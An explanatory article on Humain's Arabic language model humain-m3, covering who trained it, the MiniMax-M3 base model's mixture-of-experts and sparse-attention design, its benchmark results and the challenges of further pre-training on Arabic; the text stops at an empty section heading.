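# Humain's Arabic language model humain-m3 and its MiniMax base

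## What did Humain release, and who made it?

humain-m3 is a large language model for Arabic, a program of the same general kind as those behind ChatGPT and other chatbots. The Saudi artificial intelligence company Humain announced it on 3 September 2026 at LEAP, a technology conference in Riyadh. Humain commissioned the model from MiniMax, a developer in Shanghai that already had a large general-purpose model called MiniMax-M3, and humain-m3 is a version of that model with further training on Arabic text. Researchers and developers could try it from the day of the announcement through Humain Node, an online platform where Humain offers its own and other companies' models. Humain promised to publish the model itself later, as files that anyone could download.

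### The announcement and its vocabulary

LEAP, in its fifth edition, had opened on 31 August with more than $15 billion in launches and investments, according to MCIT's *With HRH the Crown Prince's Support, Saudi Arabia Leads AI Era* (2026), a notice from the Saudi communications ministry. Humain issued its press release on the model on 3 September (HUMAIN, 2026), and the Bahraini news site GDN Online carried the text. In it, Humain describes a "428-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model" with further pre-training on more than one trillion tokens of Arabic. Humain reports that the model had the highest average score among the leading models it compared on seven public Arabic tests. It presents the version on Humain Node as a preview for research and evaluation because safety training was unfinished. Humain was aiming to release the weights in October under MiniMax's own licence.

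A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. It reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. To write an answer, the software picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, also called weights, which are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. humain-m3 has 428 billion parameters. It is a mixture of experts, a network in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, so it uses only about 23 billion of its parameters for any one token.

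Training has two broad stages. In pre-training, the model predicts each next token in an enormous quantity of raw text. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. The model picks up most of its grammar and factual knowledge this way. Post-training follows and uses far less material, such as sample instructions with good answers, judgements about which of two answers is better, and examples of requests to refuse. This stage shapes how the model responds to people, and it includes the safety training that Humain still had to finish.

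During training, developers save copies of the model's parameters, called checkpoints. Anyone with a checkpoint and enough computing power can continue the training on different text. In Humain's release, "further pre-trained" means that someone did this with a checkpoint from the MiniMax-M3 family, using Arabic text. A model has open weights if its developer publishes a checkpoint for download. Outsiders can then run the model on their own machines, examine it and train it further, as far as the licence allows.

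### The two companies

The Public Investment Fund, Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, set up Humain in May 2025 and owns it. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who is also prime minister, chairs the board, according to *MiniMax M3“入籍”沙特，中国开源模型拿下“国家级大客户”* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Chief executive Tareq Amin previously ran the Japanese mobile operator Rakuten Mobile, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle*.

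Besides developing language models, Humain builds data centres and sells cloud computing and applications. Its products include a chatbot, Humain Chat, and a line of computers. Its partners include Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division AWS and Elon Musk's xAI, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026). AWS and Humain plan to provide up to 50 megawatts of computing capacity in Saudi Arabia by 2028, according to MCIT's *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026). By September 2026, Humain was preparing for a possible stock market listing but had not announced its date or size.

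Humain also has a role in state policy. *HumAIn* (2026), an entry that a national contact point submitted to the OECD's database of national AI policies, describes it as Saudi Arabia's national AI company and the main vehicle for AI infrastructure under Vision 2030, the government's plan to make the economy less dependent on oil. According to the entry, the fund has allocated more than $40 billion to AI ventures, including Humain. An order from Humain for a foreign developer's model is therefore close to a government purchase.

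MiniMax was founded as a private developer in early 2022 and has been listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange since January 2026. The company says it has over 300 million individual users and more than two million business and developer customers, a count Dou repeats in *Saudi Tech Firm Launches World’s First Arabic LLM Built on China’s MiniMax-M3*. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $117 million, almost four times that of a year earlier, and its net loss was $358 million, according to the Chinese newspaper Securities Times (证券时报) in *盘中飙涨逾11%，千亿大模型巨头，突迎大消息*. MiniMax released MiniMax-M3 in June 2026, three months before Humain announced the Arabic version.

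MiniMax's investors heard the news overnight. 刘 (2026) reported in *沙特基于MiniMax M3推出阿拉伯语大模型* that by 10:50 on the morning of 4 September the shares were up more than 10%, which valued the company at HKD136.1 billion. Dou put the morning's peak gain at 11.3%, but Yicai Global (2026) reported that it had narrowed to 5% by the lunch break. The shares closed at HKD361.40, up 1.8% on the day and still more than double the January offer price of HKD165. These moves are weak evidence of the deal's value to MiniMax. Humain's release did not give a price for the commission, so investors had little basis for estimating the added revenue, and one day's trading cannot isolate the effect of this news from other influences on the share price.

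### Who did the Arabic training?

Reports disagree about who made humain-m3, so it is unclear whether Saudi Arabia now has a team that can train a model of this size or has bought the work from another team.

Humain says the model was "commissioned by HUMAIN and delivered by MiniMax", and the headline of the press release includes "Developed by MiniMax". Xinhua, China's state news agency, likewise reported that Humain had entrusted a Chinese company with developing the model, in the version carried by 新浪网 as *MiniMax M3模型打造！沙特人工智能公司推出中企开发的阿拉伯语大模型* (2026). The trade newsletter Middle East AI News (2026) was slightly less clear about the two companies' roles, describing the model as "commissioned in partnership with" MiniMax.

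Other Chinese reporters credited Humain with the training. 证券时报 reported that Humain itself trained the MiniMax base on more than a trillion Arabic tokens to improve its Arabic, its fit with local culture and its ability to use tools and operate a computer. 王 (2026) put the division more sharply in *大模型出海有新模式！沙特基于MiniMax底座，打造本土阿拉伯语大模型*, an article for the official account of Xuhui, the Shanghai district where MiniMax is based. 王 wrote that MiniMax exports a foundation model and hands it to Humain's team to adapt. Liu (2026) reported a similar view in *Saudi firm launches LLM based on Chinese AI model*, published in the Chinese newspaper Global Times. Chen Jing, an analyst at the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, told Liu that the Chinese side was providing the core framework and the initial weights, while the Saudi side got infrastructure that it could control and upgrade.

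The primary text supports the first account. "Delivered" and "developed" both describe a finished product, and neither fits a company that only supplied the starting point. Humain also had good reason to claim the training if its own staff had done it. When it launched an earlier Arabic model, ALLaM 34B, Amin spoke of technology "built in Saudi Arabia by Saudi talent" on Humain's website. He made no such claim in the release for humain-m3, where he spoke of "investing" in better Arabic AI.

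The rival account also has weaker support than the number of articles suggests. Securities Times (证券时报) and 王 use the same sentence, word for word, about Humain's chairman, business and national mission, and most of it also appears in 刘's report. This suggests a shared briefing, so the three reports are probably not separate confirmations. Securities Times did attribute its news of the launch to MiniMax, which would be giving up some of its own credit if it had also said that Humain did the training. But the passage crediting Humain with the training comes later, and the reporter presents it as a personal observation. The whole article is also about other countries building on Chinese models, and crediting Humain with the training fits that theme better.

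The technical details do not settle which company trained humain-m3. MiniMax lists its M3 model at about 428 billion parameters with about 23 billion active, the same figures as for humain-m3, so the Arabic version appears to be the same network with different weights. Either company could in principle have trained it, since MiniMax had published M3's weights. The Arabic weights carry MiniMax's licence, which would be expected if MiniMax trained the model, but the licence could equally have carried over from the base model. Knowing the starting checkpoint would help more, but Humain says only that the model builds on the MiniMax-M3 "lineage", which could mean the version MiniMax published in June or an earlier, unpublished one. Training from an unpublished checkpoint would point strongly to MiniMax.

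The best reading is that MiniMax trained the model and that Humain ordered it, announced it and offers access to it. "Commissioned" could also mean that Humain supplied Arabic text, had its staff test intermediate versions or paid for the computing, but Humain didn't mention any of these in its release. It also didn't say who would do the remaining safety training, which might be someone other than MiniMax.

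### Not the first Arabic model, and not open source at launch

Saudi Arabia had Arabic-focused language models before humain-m3, so Dou was wrong to call it the world's first large language model designed specifically for Arabic, and 王 was wrong to call it Saudi Arabia's first Arabic model. *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B* recounts that the Saudi Data and AI Authority, a government agency, introduced the ALLaM family of Arabic-focused models, and that Humain later built Humain Chat on the 34-billion-parameter version. Humain was already promoting its Arabic-first models in Arab News' *How Saudi Arabia’s Humain is pushing Arabic AI to the global frontier* (2025), eleven months before the LEAP announcement.

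Outside Saudi Arabia, Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute also made Falcon-Arabic and then a successor in three sizes, which Hugging Face's *Introducing Falcon-H1-Arabic* describes. 华尔街见闻 correctly reported at the time that ALLaM and models from the Emirates and Qatar had all come earlier. The error does not seem to be Humain's, since its release for humain-m3 mentions the ALLaM family by name. Dou's headline, "World's First Arabic LLM Built on China's MiniMax-M3", makes a much narrower claim than the article under it, and that claim may well be true.

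humain-m3's size is more likely to be new. It has more than twelve times as many parameters as ALLaM 34B or the largest Falcon-H1-Arabic model, which have 34 billion each, but it uses only about 23 billion of its parameters for each token.

Reporters mostly applied the term "open source" to the base model, MiniMax-M3, but readers could easily assume it also covers the Arabic one. The term is imprecise even for MiniMax-M3, which is more accurately called "open weights". Software developers normally use "open source" for code that anyone may use for any purpose, including to make money, but NVIDIA's page for the model, *MiniMax-M3*, describes it as ready for non-commercial use.

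On 3 September neither label fitted humain-m3. Humain had announced a plan to release the weights and a target month, but until the release outsiders could only send text to the model through Humain Node. They could not inspect the parameters, run a private copy or check whether the model had changed from one day to the next. Humain has previously given outsiders more access to a much smaller model. The page for HUMAIN's *ALLaM-7B-Instruct-preview* gives the commands for downloading that model and running it on one's own computer.

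## How does the MiniMax-M3 model underneath it work?

MiniMax-M3 takes text, images and video as input and produces text. MiniMax opened it to customers at the start of June 2026 and released the weights on 12 June, according to *Day Zero* (2026), a notice from Modular, a company that hosts AI models. humain-m3 appears to be the same network with different weights, so M3's design should carry over to it, but M3's test scores may not, because further training can raise or lower them.

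### A few experts at a time

M3 turns each token into a list of 6,144 numbers and passes it through 60 layers. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step, which then transforms each token's numbers separately. Most of the parameters are in the feed-forward steps, where the mixture of experts reduces computation.

According to the research firm SemiAnalysis's summary of the configuration that MiniMax published with the weights, the first three layers each have one ordinary feed-forward network. The other 57 layers each have 128 smaller networks, called experts, plus a shared expert that processes every token. A small network called a router scores the 128 experts using the numbers that represent the token, and only the four highest-scoring experts run. The layer adds their outputs, weighted by score, to that of the shared expert.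 The router also applies a correction to each expert's score, a technique developers commonly use to stop a few experts from receiving most of the tokens.

The router and the expert networks are trained together, and nobody assigns the experts subjects such as law or medicine. In every layer, the router chooses four experts separately for each token, from more than ten million possible sets of four.

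The configuration also explains the gap between total and active parameters. Each expert consists of three grids of 6,144 by 3,072 numbers, or about 57 million parameters. With 129 experts in each of 57 layers, the experts contain about 416 billion parameters, 97% of the model. Each token uses five experts per layer, or about 16 billion parameters across the 57 layers. Attention and the first three layers add roughly 7 billion that every token uses. The sum matches MiniMax's figure of about 23 billion active parameters, 5.4% of the 428 billion total. The chipmaker NVIDIA lists 22 billion in *Deploy Long-Context Reasoning and Agentic Workflows with MiniMax M3*.

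The number of active parameters determines how much computation a token takes. Each active parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so each token needs roughly 46 billion operations, not counting those that compare it with earlier text. A model of the same size without experts would need about 856 billion.

Memory use depends on the total number of parameters, because the next token may need any of the experts, so all of them must be loaded. At two bytes per parameter, the precision of MiniMax's main release, the weights alone take up about 856 GB. The launch instructions for vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, split M3 across eight processors. MiniMax also released a version with eight bits per parameter, about half as large, and NVIDIA (2026) published one with four, which needs roughly 214 GB. Lower precision can reduce accuracy somewhat.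 Anyone who runs humain-m3 privately will need the same amount of memory.

### Why long texts are expensive

Attention lets a model connect a pronoun to a name, or a question to a clause 200 pages earlier. For every token, the model computes a query, a key and a value, each a short list of numbers. It compares the current token's query with the key of every token so far, including its own, and a close match gives that token a large weight. The result is the weighted average of the values. If q is the query, k the keys and d the length of each list, the weight on token i is

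weightᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ / √d)

where the sum runs over all the tokens so far. A text of 1,000 tokens takes about 500,000 comparisons, and a text of a million tokens takes about 500 billion. Making the text a thousand times longer therefore multiplies the work by a million. M3 also repeats the process with 64 different queries per token in each layer. To save memory, 16 queries share each key and value, so they form four groups, an arrangement known as grouped-query attention.

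For the M2 series, MiniMax tested attention designs that needed less computation. These looked only at a window of recent text or replaced the comparisons with a simpler running summary. On one word-extraction task with 128,000 tokens of text, the score fell from 90 with full attention to 72 with a window, according to VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism*. MiniMax went back to full attention and used it in all 62 of M2's layers. For M3, it needed a method that used less computation on long texts but could still reach any part of them.

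### How M3 selects what to read

Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, set out the method, known as MSA. Most of them work at MiniMax. For each new token, a layer with MSA does the following:

1. It treats the text so far as blocks of 128 tokens. A text of a million tokens has about 8,000 blocks.
2. A small extra component, the index branch, compares a cheap query with a cheap key for every earlier token. There is one such query for each of the four groups.
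3. Each block receives the score of its best-matching token, so one highly relevant word is enough to bring in the whole block.
4. Each group keeps 16 blocks, always including the one that contains the current token.
5. Ordinary attention then runs on those 16 blocks, at most 2,048 tokens.

The layer skips the full keys and values of everything else. At a million tokens, each group reads about 0.2% of the text in detail. But the four groups can select different blocks, as can each layer, so the model as a whole draws on much more than 2,048 tokens. Every group that Lai and colleagues plotted kept nearby text and the very beginning, and used its remaining places for different distant passages.

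MiniMax's method selects blocks of tokens, whereas an earlier method by DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, selects individual tokens and makes all queries share one selection. Selecting blocks is less precise, but the tokens in a block lie next to each other in memory, which suits graphics processors. MiniMax's software also loads each block only once and processes all the queries that need it together.

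Lai and colleagues give a formula for the number of operations attention requires. With M3's dimensions and a text of N tokens, full attention takes on average 16,384 × N operations per token in each layer. MSA takes 512 × N to score the blocks, plus a fixed 67 million for attention on the selected ones. The values in the table are calculated from these two expressions.

| Length of text (tokens) | Full attention (million operations) | MSA (million operations) | Saving |
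|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 134 | 71 | 1.9 times |
| 32,768 | 537 | 84 | 6.4 times |
| 131,072 | 2,147 | 134 | 16 times |
| 1,048,576 | 17,180 | 604 | 28.4 times |

The last row reproduces the 28.4-fold saving that Lai and colleagues report. Scoring still covers every earlier token, so the computation it needs keeps growing with the text, at one thirty-second of the rate of full attention. Under the formula, the saving can therefore never exceed 32-fold, and there is none below about 4,200 tokens. MSA saves a great deal of computation when someone loads a whole archive or a large body of program code, but none when someone asks a chatbot a short question.

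MSA reads fewer keys and values but still keeps them all, since a later token may need the ones it skipped. vLLM stores them in the usual way and applies the selection only when computing. At two bytes per number, M3's keys and values for a million tokens take up about 129 GB, on top of the weights.

### Training the selector

Ordinary training cannot teach the index branch which blocks to select. It adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that improves the prediction, but a block is either selected or not, so a small adjustment usually doesn't change the selection. Lai and colleagues therefore trained the index branch to produce a distribution similar to the weights that full-strength attention assigned to the selected tokens, averaged over the 16 queries in a group.

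They arrived at the final recipe through experiments on a pilot model with about 10 billion parameters. At first they let the training signal for the index branch flow back into the rest of the model. Stronger settings made training collapse within a few hundred steps, while milder ones slowly lowered scores on short tasks, apparently because the signal pushed the main model toward simpler attention that was easier to imitate. Confining the signal to the index branch fixed both problems.

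A warm-up also helped. The model uses full attention for a short initial period while the index branch learns to match it, and the selection takes effect afterward. Without the warm-up, the early selections are nearly random and the main model learns from irrelevant text. After the warm-up, the index branch trains only on blocks it has already selected, so it gets no direct correction when it misses a useful one.

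Another experiment is relevant to MiniMax's earlier failure with windows. Lai and colleagues compared MSA with a model that read the same number of tokens but always chose the first block and the most recent text. That model was worse at predicting the text of agent tasks throughout training, which suggests that selecting by content, and not just by position, is worth the extra computation. Block size mattered less. Increasing it from 32 to 128 tokens barely changed how well the model predicted text, although the score for finding information in 32,000 tokens fell from 66.1 to 64.6.

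### Does skipping text make the model worse?

The main test used a model with 109 billion parameters, about a quarter of M3's size. Lai and colleagues trained three versions on three trillion tokens each. The first used full attention throughout and the second used MSA almost from the start. The third switched to MSA after 2.6 trillion tokens. These are some of the scores, where higher is better:

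| Test | Full attention | MSA from the start | Switched to MSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 67.0 | 67.2 | 66.8 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 76.2 | 77.7 | 73.7 |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 61.0 | 64.0 | 57.9 |
| Retrieval from 32,000 tokens (RULER) | 75.0 | 77.5 | 75.7 |
| Understanding web pages (VisualWebBench) | 55.6 | 68.4 | 59.4 |

On this evidence, MSA lowers quality little or not at all. The gains are uncertain, though, because nothing in the method explains why reading less text would improve the web page score by 13 points, and with one training run per version, part of each difference is probably chance. The version that switched late did somewhat worse on mathematics and programming.

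Lai and colleagues then trained that version on about 140 billion more tokens of long texts and tested it at a length of 128,000 tokens. It scored 72.1 on RULER, compared with 72.0 for full attention. On HELMET, a broader set of long-text tasks, it scored 45.9, compared with 46.5 for full attention. Its largest loss was 2.1 points, on ranking and using retrieved documents. Lai and colleagues acknowledge a gap in retrieval from long texts. Their longest test covers only an eighth of the million tokens M3 accepts, so these results can't show how reliably M3 finds a detail in a full-length text.

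There is little outside evidence on the method itself. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of attention methods, confirms that M3 uses MSA in 57 of its 60 layers but does not test the design. *Native Position Reindexing for Sparse Attention* (2026) tried to convert another open model, OLMo-3, to an MSA-style design and then adopted a different method. That is weak evidence against Lai and colleagues' expectation that the recipe will transfer to other models with little change.

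### How much faster than M2?

According to MiniMax's model card, at a million tokens M3 reads input 9 times faster than M2, writes output 15 times faster and needs one twentieth of the computing per token. MiniMax did not name the hardware behind this comparison. Lai and colleagues report speed-ups of 14.2 times for reading and 7.6 times for writing, but they compare MSA with full attention in the design of their 109-billion-parameter model, on Nvidia's H800 chip.

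MiniMax's figure of one twentieth probably counts only attention, and only in the layers that use MSA, because it is hard to reproduce for the whole model. At a million tokens, M3's first three layers, which still use full attention, take about 52 billion operations per token, more than the 34 billion for the 57 sparse layers together. The active parameters add 46 billion, for a total of around 130 billion. If that were a twentieth of what M2 needed, M2 would have needed 2.6 trillion. This is unlikely, because by the same arithmetic M3 would need only about 1.1 trillion with full attention in every layer, roughly eight times its current total, and M2 was a smaller model. Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* lists M2 at 229.9 billion parameters, with 9.8 billion active.

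The comparison is also partly hypothetical, because M2.7, a later model in the M2 series, accepted only 200,000 tokens. In practice, M3 can handle longer inputs than its predecessor could. MiniMax guarantees customers 512,000 tokens and offers up to a million, but charges more for inputs above 512,000.

### Images, video and thinking

MiniMax trained M3 on text, images and video together from the first step, as it explained in its launch post, *MiniMax M3* (2026), whereas many developers train a model on text and add image recognition afterwards. Much of the material was interleaved, with pictures in their original places among the text. MiniMax wrote that its rebuilt data pipeline could now scale to the order of 100 trillion tokens. NVIDIA restated this as M3 having trained on about 100 trillion tokens, which is more than MiniMax claimed.

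M3 cuts a picture into squares of 14 by 14 pixels. A separate network of about 600 million parameters converts the squares into lists of 6,144 numbers, the same form that text tokens take, and M3 merges neighbouring squares to save space. An image at the largest standard size, 2,016 pixels on each side, takes up about 5,200 positions in the text. The same layers then process both words and pictures.

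M3 can also write out intermediate reasoning before it answers, which developers call thinking. A customer can switch thinking on or off for each request, or choose an adaptive setting in which the model determines whether extra reasoning is worthwhile. Thinking helps with mathematics, programming and long tasks, but each thinking token costs as much to produce as a token of the answer. *MiniMax-M3* (2026) reports that M3 wrote about 91 million tokens during evaluations by the testing company Artificial Analysis, of which 81 million were reasoning.

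### How good was it, and how good is it now?

MiniMax promoted M3 mainly for programming and agent work, in which a model uses tools such as a browser or a command line to carry out a task over many steps. According to MiniMax's scores, collected by SemiAnalysis, M3 resolved 80.5% of the real software problems in SWE-Bench Verified and 59.0% in the harder SWE-Bench Pro. It scored 66.0% on command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 83.5% on BrowseComp, which tests finding obscure facts online. On SWE-Bench Pro, MiniMax placed M3 above GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and just below Claude Opus 4.7.

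MiniMax ran most of these tests on its own systems and created some of the benchmarks itself. It also reports inconsistent scores for OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a desktop computer. The score table lists 75.2%, but MiniMax's notes on method give 70.06% with a limit of 200 steps.

The launch post also describes a demonstration in which M3 spent about 24 hours improving a piece of code for Nvidia processors. It made 147 submissions and raised the code's speed from 7.6% to 71.3% of the chip's peak. Its best version was the 145th, so it was still improving the code after most of the other models MiniMax tried had stopped. This is a single run, and MiniMax selected it.

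Independent results from June broadly suggest that M3 was a strong model at launch. It scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, against 50 for M2.7 and 54 for each of the best open-weight rivals. It correctly answered 93% of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond. On MMMU-Pro, which tests reasoning about images, it scored about 80%, slightly above the 78.1% MiniMax reported. But it trailed the leading closed models on a test of professional tasks from 44 occupations, with a rating of about 1,670 against 1,890 for Claude Opus 4.8.

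Its factual knowledge looked weaker. On a test that lets models decline to answer, M3 attempted only 30.9% of the questions, the lowest share among comparable models. It got 15.0% of all the questions right, or about half of those it tried. Declining this often avoids many false answers, but it also leaves many questions about specialised facts unanswered.

By late November 2026, M3 had fallen behind comparable models, scoring 19 on Artificial Analysis's revised index against a median of 23. It had scored 55 before Artificial Analysis replaced the tests with harder ones, so the drop doesn't measure a decline in the model. But its position relative to other models shows how quickly the field had advanced in under six months.

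### The models that followed

MiniMax launched M3.1 Flash on 19 October 2026 and released its weights on 23 October, according to TechNode's *MiniMax releases open weights for 428-billion-parameter M3.1 Flash model* (2026). The model has the same number of total and active parameters as M3 but runs more efficiently. MiniMax trained it to work with lower-precision numbers, and it uses speculative decoding, in which a method that needs less compute drafts several tokens and the full model checks them together. Before the next release, Artificial Analysis ranked it first among MiniMax's models for intelligence, time per task and price.

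MiniMax launched M4 on the evening of 3 December, 刘 (2026) reported in *MiniMax发布旗舰模型M4*. It has 2.74 trillion parameters, of which 66 billion, or 2.4%, are active for each token. All 68 of its layers use a second version of the attention method, so it no longer has the full-attention layers that make M3 less efficient on very long texts. MiniMax says the new version needs a quarter of the previous one's memory for keys and values and lets the model generate text eight times as fast. The company designed M4 to run on Chinese chips, including Huawei's, as well as Nvidia's. MiniMax had not released the weights at launch but has promised to do so after safety evaluations, according to *MiniMax M4*, a listing in TrustList's software directory.

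humain-m3 doesn't get these improvements automatically, because it was trained from an older checkpoint. Humain would need someone to repeat the Arabic training on a newer checkpoint. M3.1 Flash would fit on the same machines as humain-m3, but M4's weights would take up about 5.5 terabytes at two bytes each, more than six times as much as humain-m3's.

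## How was it trained further on Arabic?

Humain has published very little about the Arabic training beyond its size, more than one trillion tokens. In the release that GDN Online carried, Humain calls the text "Arabic-native content" without defining the phrase, which most naturally means text originally written in Arabic rather than translated into it.

Humain did not state:

- where the text came from, or whether anyone licensed it
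- how much of it is dialect, religious text or text generated by other models
- how much English, Chinese or program code went in alongside the Arabic
- whether the trillion tokens include repeated passes over the same text
- whether the model uses M3's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, or a modified one
- what hardware the training ran on, where and for how long
- who holds the data now

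Humain had a large Arabic collection of its own. Its promotional page *POWERING THE NEXT GENERATION OF AI* advertises more than 500 billion Arabic tokens and more than 394,000 Arabic books for its earlier model, ALLaM 34B. Humain hasn't said whether it gave any of this to MiniMax.

### Further pre-training or post-training?

Reporters described the Arabic stage in conflicting ways. 孙 (2026) wrote in the Shanghai Securities News article *沙特HUMAIN基于MiniMax M3推出阿拉伯语大模型* that the trillion tokens went into 后训练 (post-training), and 刘 wrote the same. Wallstreetcn mentioned continued training on the trillion tokens in one passage and "only" post-training in another. Middle East AI News left out the word "further", so readers could think the model was trained from scratch on Arabic text.

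Humain's wording, "further pre-trained", is almost certainly right, because a trillion tokens is far too much for ordinary post-training. Post-training for ALLaM 7B, a smaller Saudi model, used seven million instructions and 260,000 preference pairs, according to Humain's page for it. Even at 1,000 tokens each, the instructions come to 7 billion tokens, less than 1% of what humain-m3 received. The Chinese reporters may have meant any training after M3 was finished.

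humain-m3 has probably had some Arabic post-training as well. A model fresh from training on raw text tends to continue a question instead of answering it, which would make it a poor preview for developers. But Humain has described no post-training apart from the unfinished safety work.

### Continued pre-training as a procedure

Continued pre-training, the usual term for this stage, has the same objective as the original pre-training. For a text of T tokens, the training software reduces a quantity called the loss, which falls as the model gives the actual next tokens higher probabilities p:

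loss = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(tokenₜ | all earlier tokens)

Developers usually proceed as follows:

1. They load a trained checkpoint, preferably one from before post-training.
2. They reset the learning rate, which controls how far each adjustment moves the parameters. Pre-training normally ends with a rate near zero, at which the model would learn almost nothing new. Developers raise it over a short warm-up and then lower it again.
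3. They mix the new text with text like that in the original training.
4. They train on the mixture, often ending with a short phase in which the rate falls to zero, known as annealing.
5. They repeat the post-training, because training on raw text weakens the model's habits of following instructions and refusing some requests.

Further training on Arabic is harder for M3 than for a simpler model because its routers have to distribute Arabic tokens sensibly among the experts, and its index branch has to find the relevant blocks in Arabic text. A run on short Arabic passages would also give it no practice with images or very long inputs. Humain mentions neither skill in its release.

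### Forgetting and replay

The parameters that help a neural network predict Arabic words also help it predict English prose and Python code. If the training text is all Arabic, the loss measures only the Arabic predictions, so the training software will make an adjustment that slightly improves them even if it badly damages the Python ones. Over many steps, the model can lose earlier abilities, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

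Replay limits the damage by keeping old kinds of text in the mixture. If a is the share of Arabic, the software now reduces

total loss = a × (loss on Arabic) + (1 − a) × (loss on other text)

If the training mix includes English and code, any damage to the model's performance on them raises the total loss, and later updates counteract it. A low learning rate also helps by keeping the parameters closer to their original values. MiniMax could reuse M3's own training data for the mix, but another developer would have to substitute public English text and code.

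The most detailed published example is *Fanar 2.0* (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the Qatar Computing Research Institute adapted Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. Most of the training text was a mix of about 45% Arabic, 45% English and 10% code, and the institute kept the learning rate at or below one millionth. The average score on a set of English tests was 79.99% before the training and 80.10% after it. *Fanar 2.0* reports no full-scale run without English text, so the result doesn't separate the effect of replay from that of the low learning rate.

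ALLaM 7B followed a similar principle from the beginning. Its developers trained it from scratch on 4 trillion English tokens, and then on 1.2 trillion tokens of mixed Arabic and English. On its page, HUMAIN credits this recipe with preserving the model's English, but gives no scores from before the Arabic stage. The finished model scored 16.1% on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions in English, on which Qwen2.5-7B from the Chinese company Alibaba scored 50.6%. The model may have forgotten facts during the Arabic stage, its original training may have covered fewer of them, or it may have given answers in a form that the scoring program didn't accept.

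The mix of training data is therefore among the most important undisclosed facts about humain-m3. If MiniMax used the Qatari proportions, training on a trillion Arabic tokens would have required about 2.2 trillion tokens in total. If it used only Arabic, humain-m3 may have lost some of M3's skill at programming and agent work. Wallstreetcn presents M3's general abilities as carrying over to the Arabic model, but whether they do depends on how MiniMax limited forgetting.

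### What makes Arabic hard

Abbas and colleagues report that over 400 million people speak Arabic, but only about 0.5% of web text is in Arabic, compared with about 46% in English. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), a report on building another Arabic model, gives a similar figure of 0.6% of pages in two 2025 releases of Common Crawl, a public web archive. The shortage is worse in science and engineering, so Abbas and colleagues added machine-translated text to cover technical vocabulary. If "Arabic-native" excludes translations, humain-m3's Arabic text may also lack material in these subjects.

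Arabic builds words by fitting a root, usually of three consonants, into patterns of vowels and extra letters. The root k-t-b gives *kitāb* (book), *kātib* (writer), *maktab* (office) and *yaktubu* (he writes). Conjunctions, prepositions and object pronouns also attach directly to the word. One root can produce hundreds of written forms, and many of them may appear only rarely in a model's training text.

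Written Arabic normally leaves out short vowels. The three letters كتب can stand for *kataba* (he wrote), *kutiba* (it was written) or *kutub* (books), and both readers and language models have to use the context to tell which is meant.

The dialects add another difficulty. Newspapers, laws and schoolbooks use Modern Standard Arabic, but people speak regional dialects, and speakers of different dialects can't always understand each other. "What do you want?", addressed to a man, is *mādhā turīd* in the standard language, *ʿāyiz ēh* in Cairo, *shū biddak* in Beirut and *shnū bghīti* in Casablanca. Dialects have no standard spelling. In messages, many people also write them in Latin letters, with digits for sounds the Latin alphabet lacks, such as 3 for ʿayn and 7 for a strong h, so *ḥabībī* ("my dear") becomes "7abibi".

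Developers disagree about what to do with dialect text. For Falcon-H1-Arabic, the Technology Innovation Institute substantially expanded its dialect sources, according to Hugging Face. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on another family of Arabic models, treats instruction training in dialect separately from that in standard Arabic and English. In *AQL-Lite*, Boukhalfa, Bouache and Dahmane (2026) removed everything that their software classified as dialect, and every document in which fewer than 70% of the characters were Arabic. They acknowledge that the second rule probably also removed programming tutorials and scientific text with Latin terms. Humain's phrase "Arabic-native content" could describe either policy, so users in Cairo or Casablanca can't tell from it how well the model handles their dialects.

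### How tokenizers split Arabic

Many tokenizers begin with single bytes, the basic units of computer text, and repeatedly merge the pair that occurs most often in a sample of text. If the sample is mostly English, common English words become single tokens, while Arabic words stay split into several. Arabic also starts at a disadvantage because the standard encoding uses two bytes for each Arabic letter and one for each English letter.

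The Arabic word وسيكتبونها means "and they will write it". A typical tokenizer turns the English phrase into five tokens, one per word. The Arabic word has ten letters, or 20 bytes, so a tokenizer that had learned no Arabic merges would need 20 tokens. One with a good Arabic vocabulary might need five, for *wa* (and), *sa* (will), *yaktub* (write), *ūna* (they) and *hā* (it). These splits are illustrative, and M3's tokenizer may divide the word differently.

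When the same text takes more tokens, customers who pay by the token are charged more, answers are slower, and less text fits in the model's input. Token counts also become harder to compare. HUMAIN reports 500 billion tokens for ALLaM 34B and also gives a figure of more than 380 billion words. If both figures describe the same text, ALLaM's tokenizer uses about 1.3 tokens per Arabic word. At that rate, humain-m3's trillion tokens would be about 760 billion words, but if M3's tokenizer uses 2.5 tokens per word, they would be only 400 billion. humain-m3 may therefore have been trained on anywhere from roughly the same amount of Arabic as ALLaM 34B to twice as much.

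Developers can add Arabic tokens to a model's vocabulary, but the model then has to learn each new token from scratch. The published size of humain-m3 doesn't show whether MiniMax did this, because 50,000 new tokens would add about 0.6 billion parameters at M3's dimensions, too few to notice in a rounded total of 428 billion. Boukhalfa and colleagues kept the existing vocabulary and retrained the numbers that represent each token.

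### What experiments on other models found

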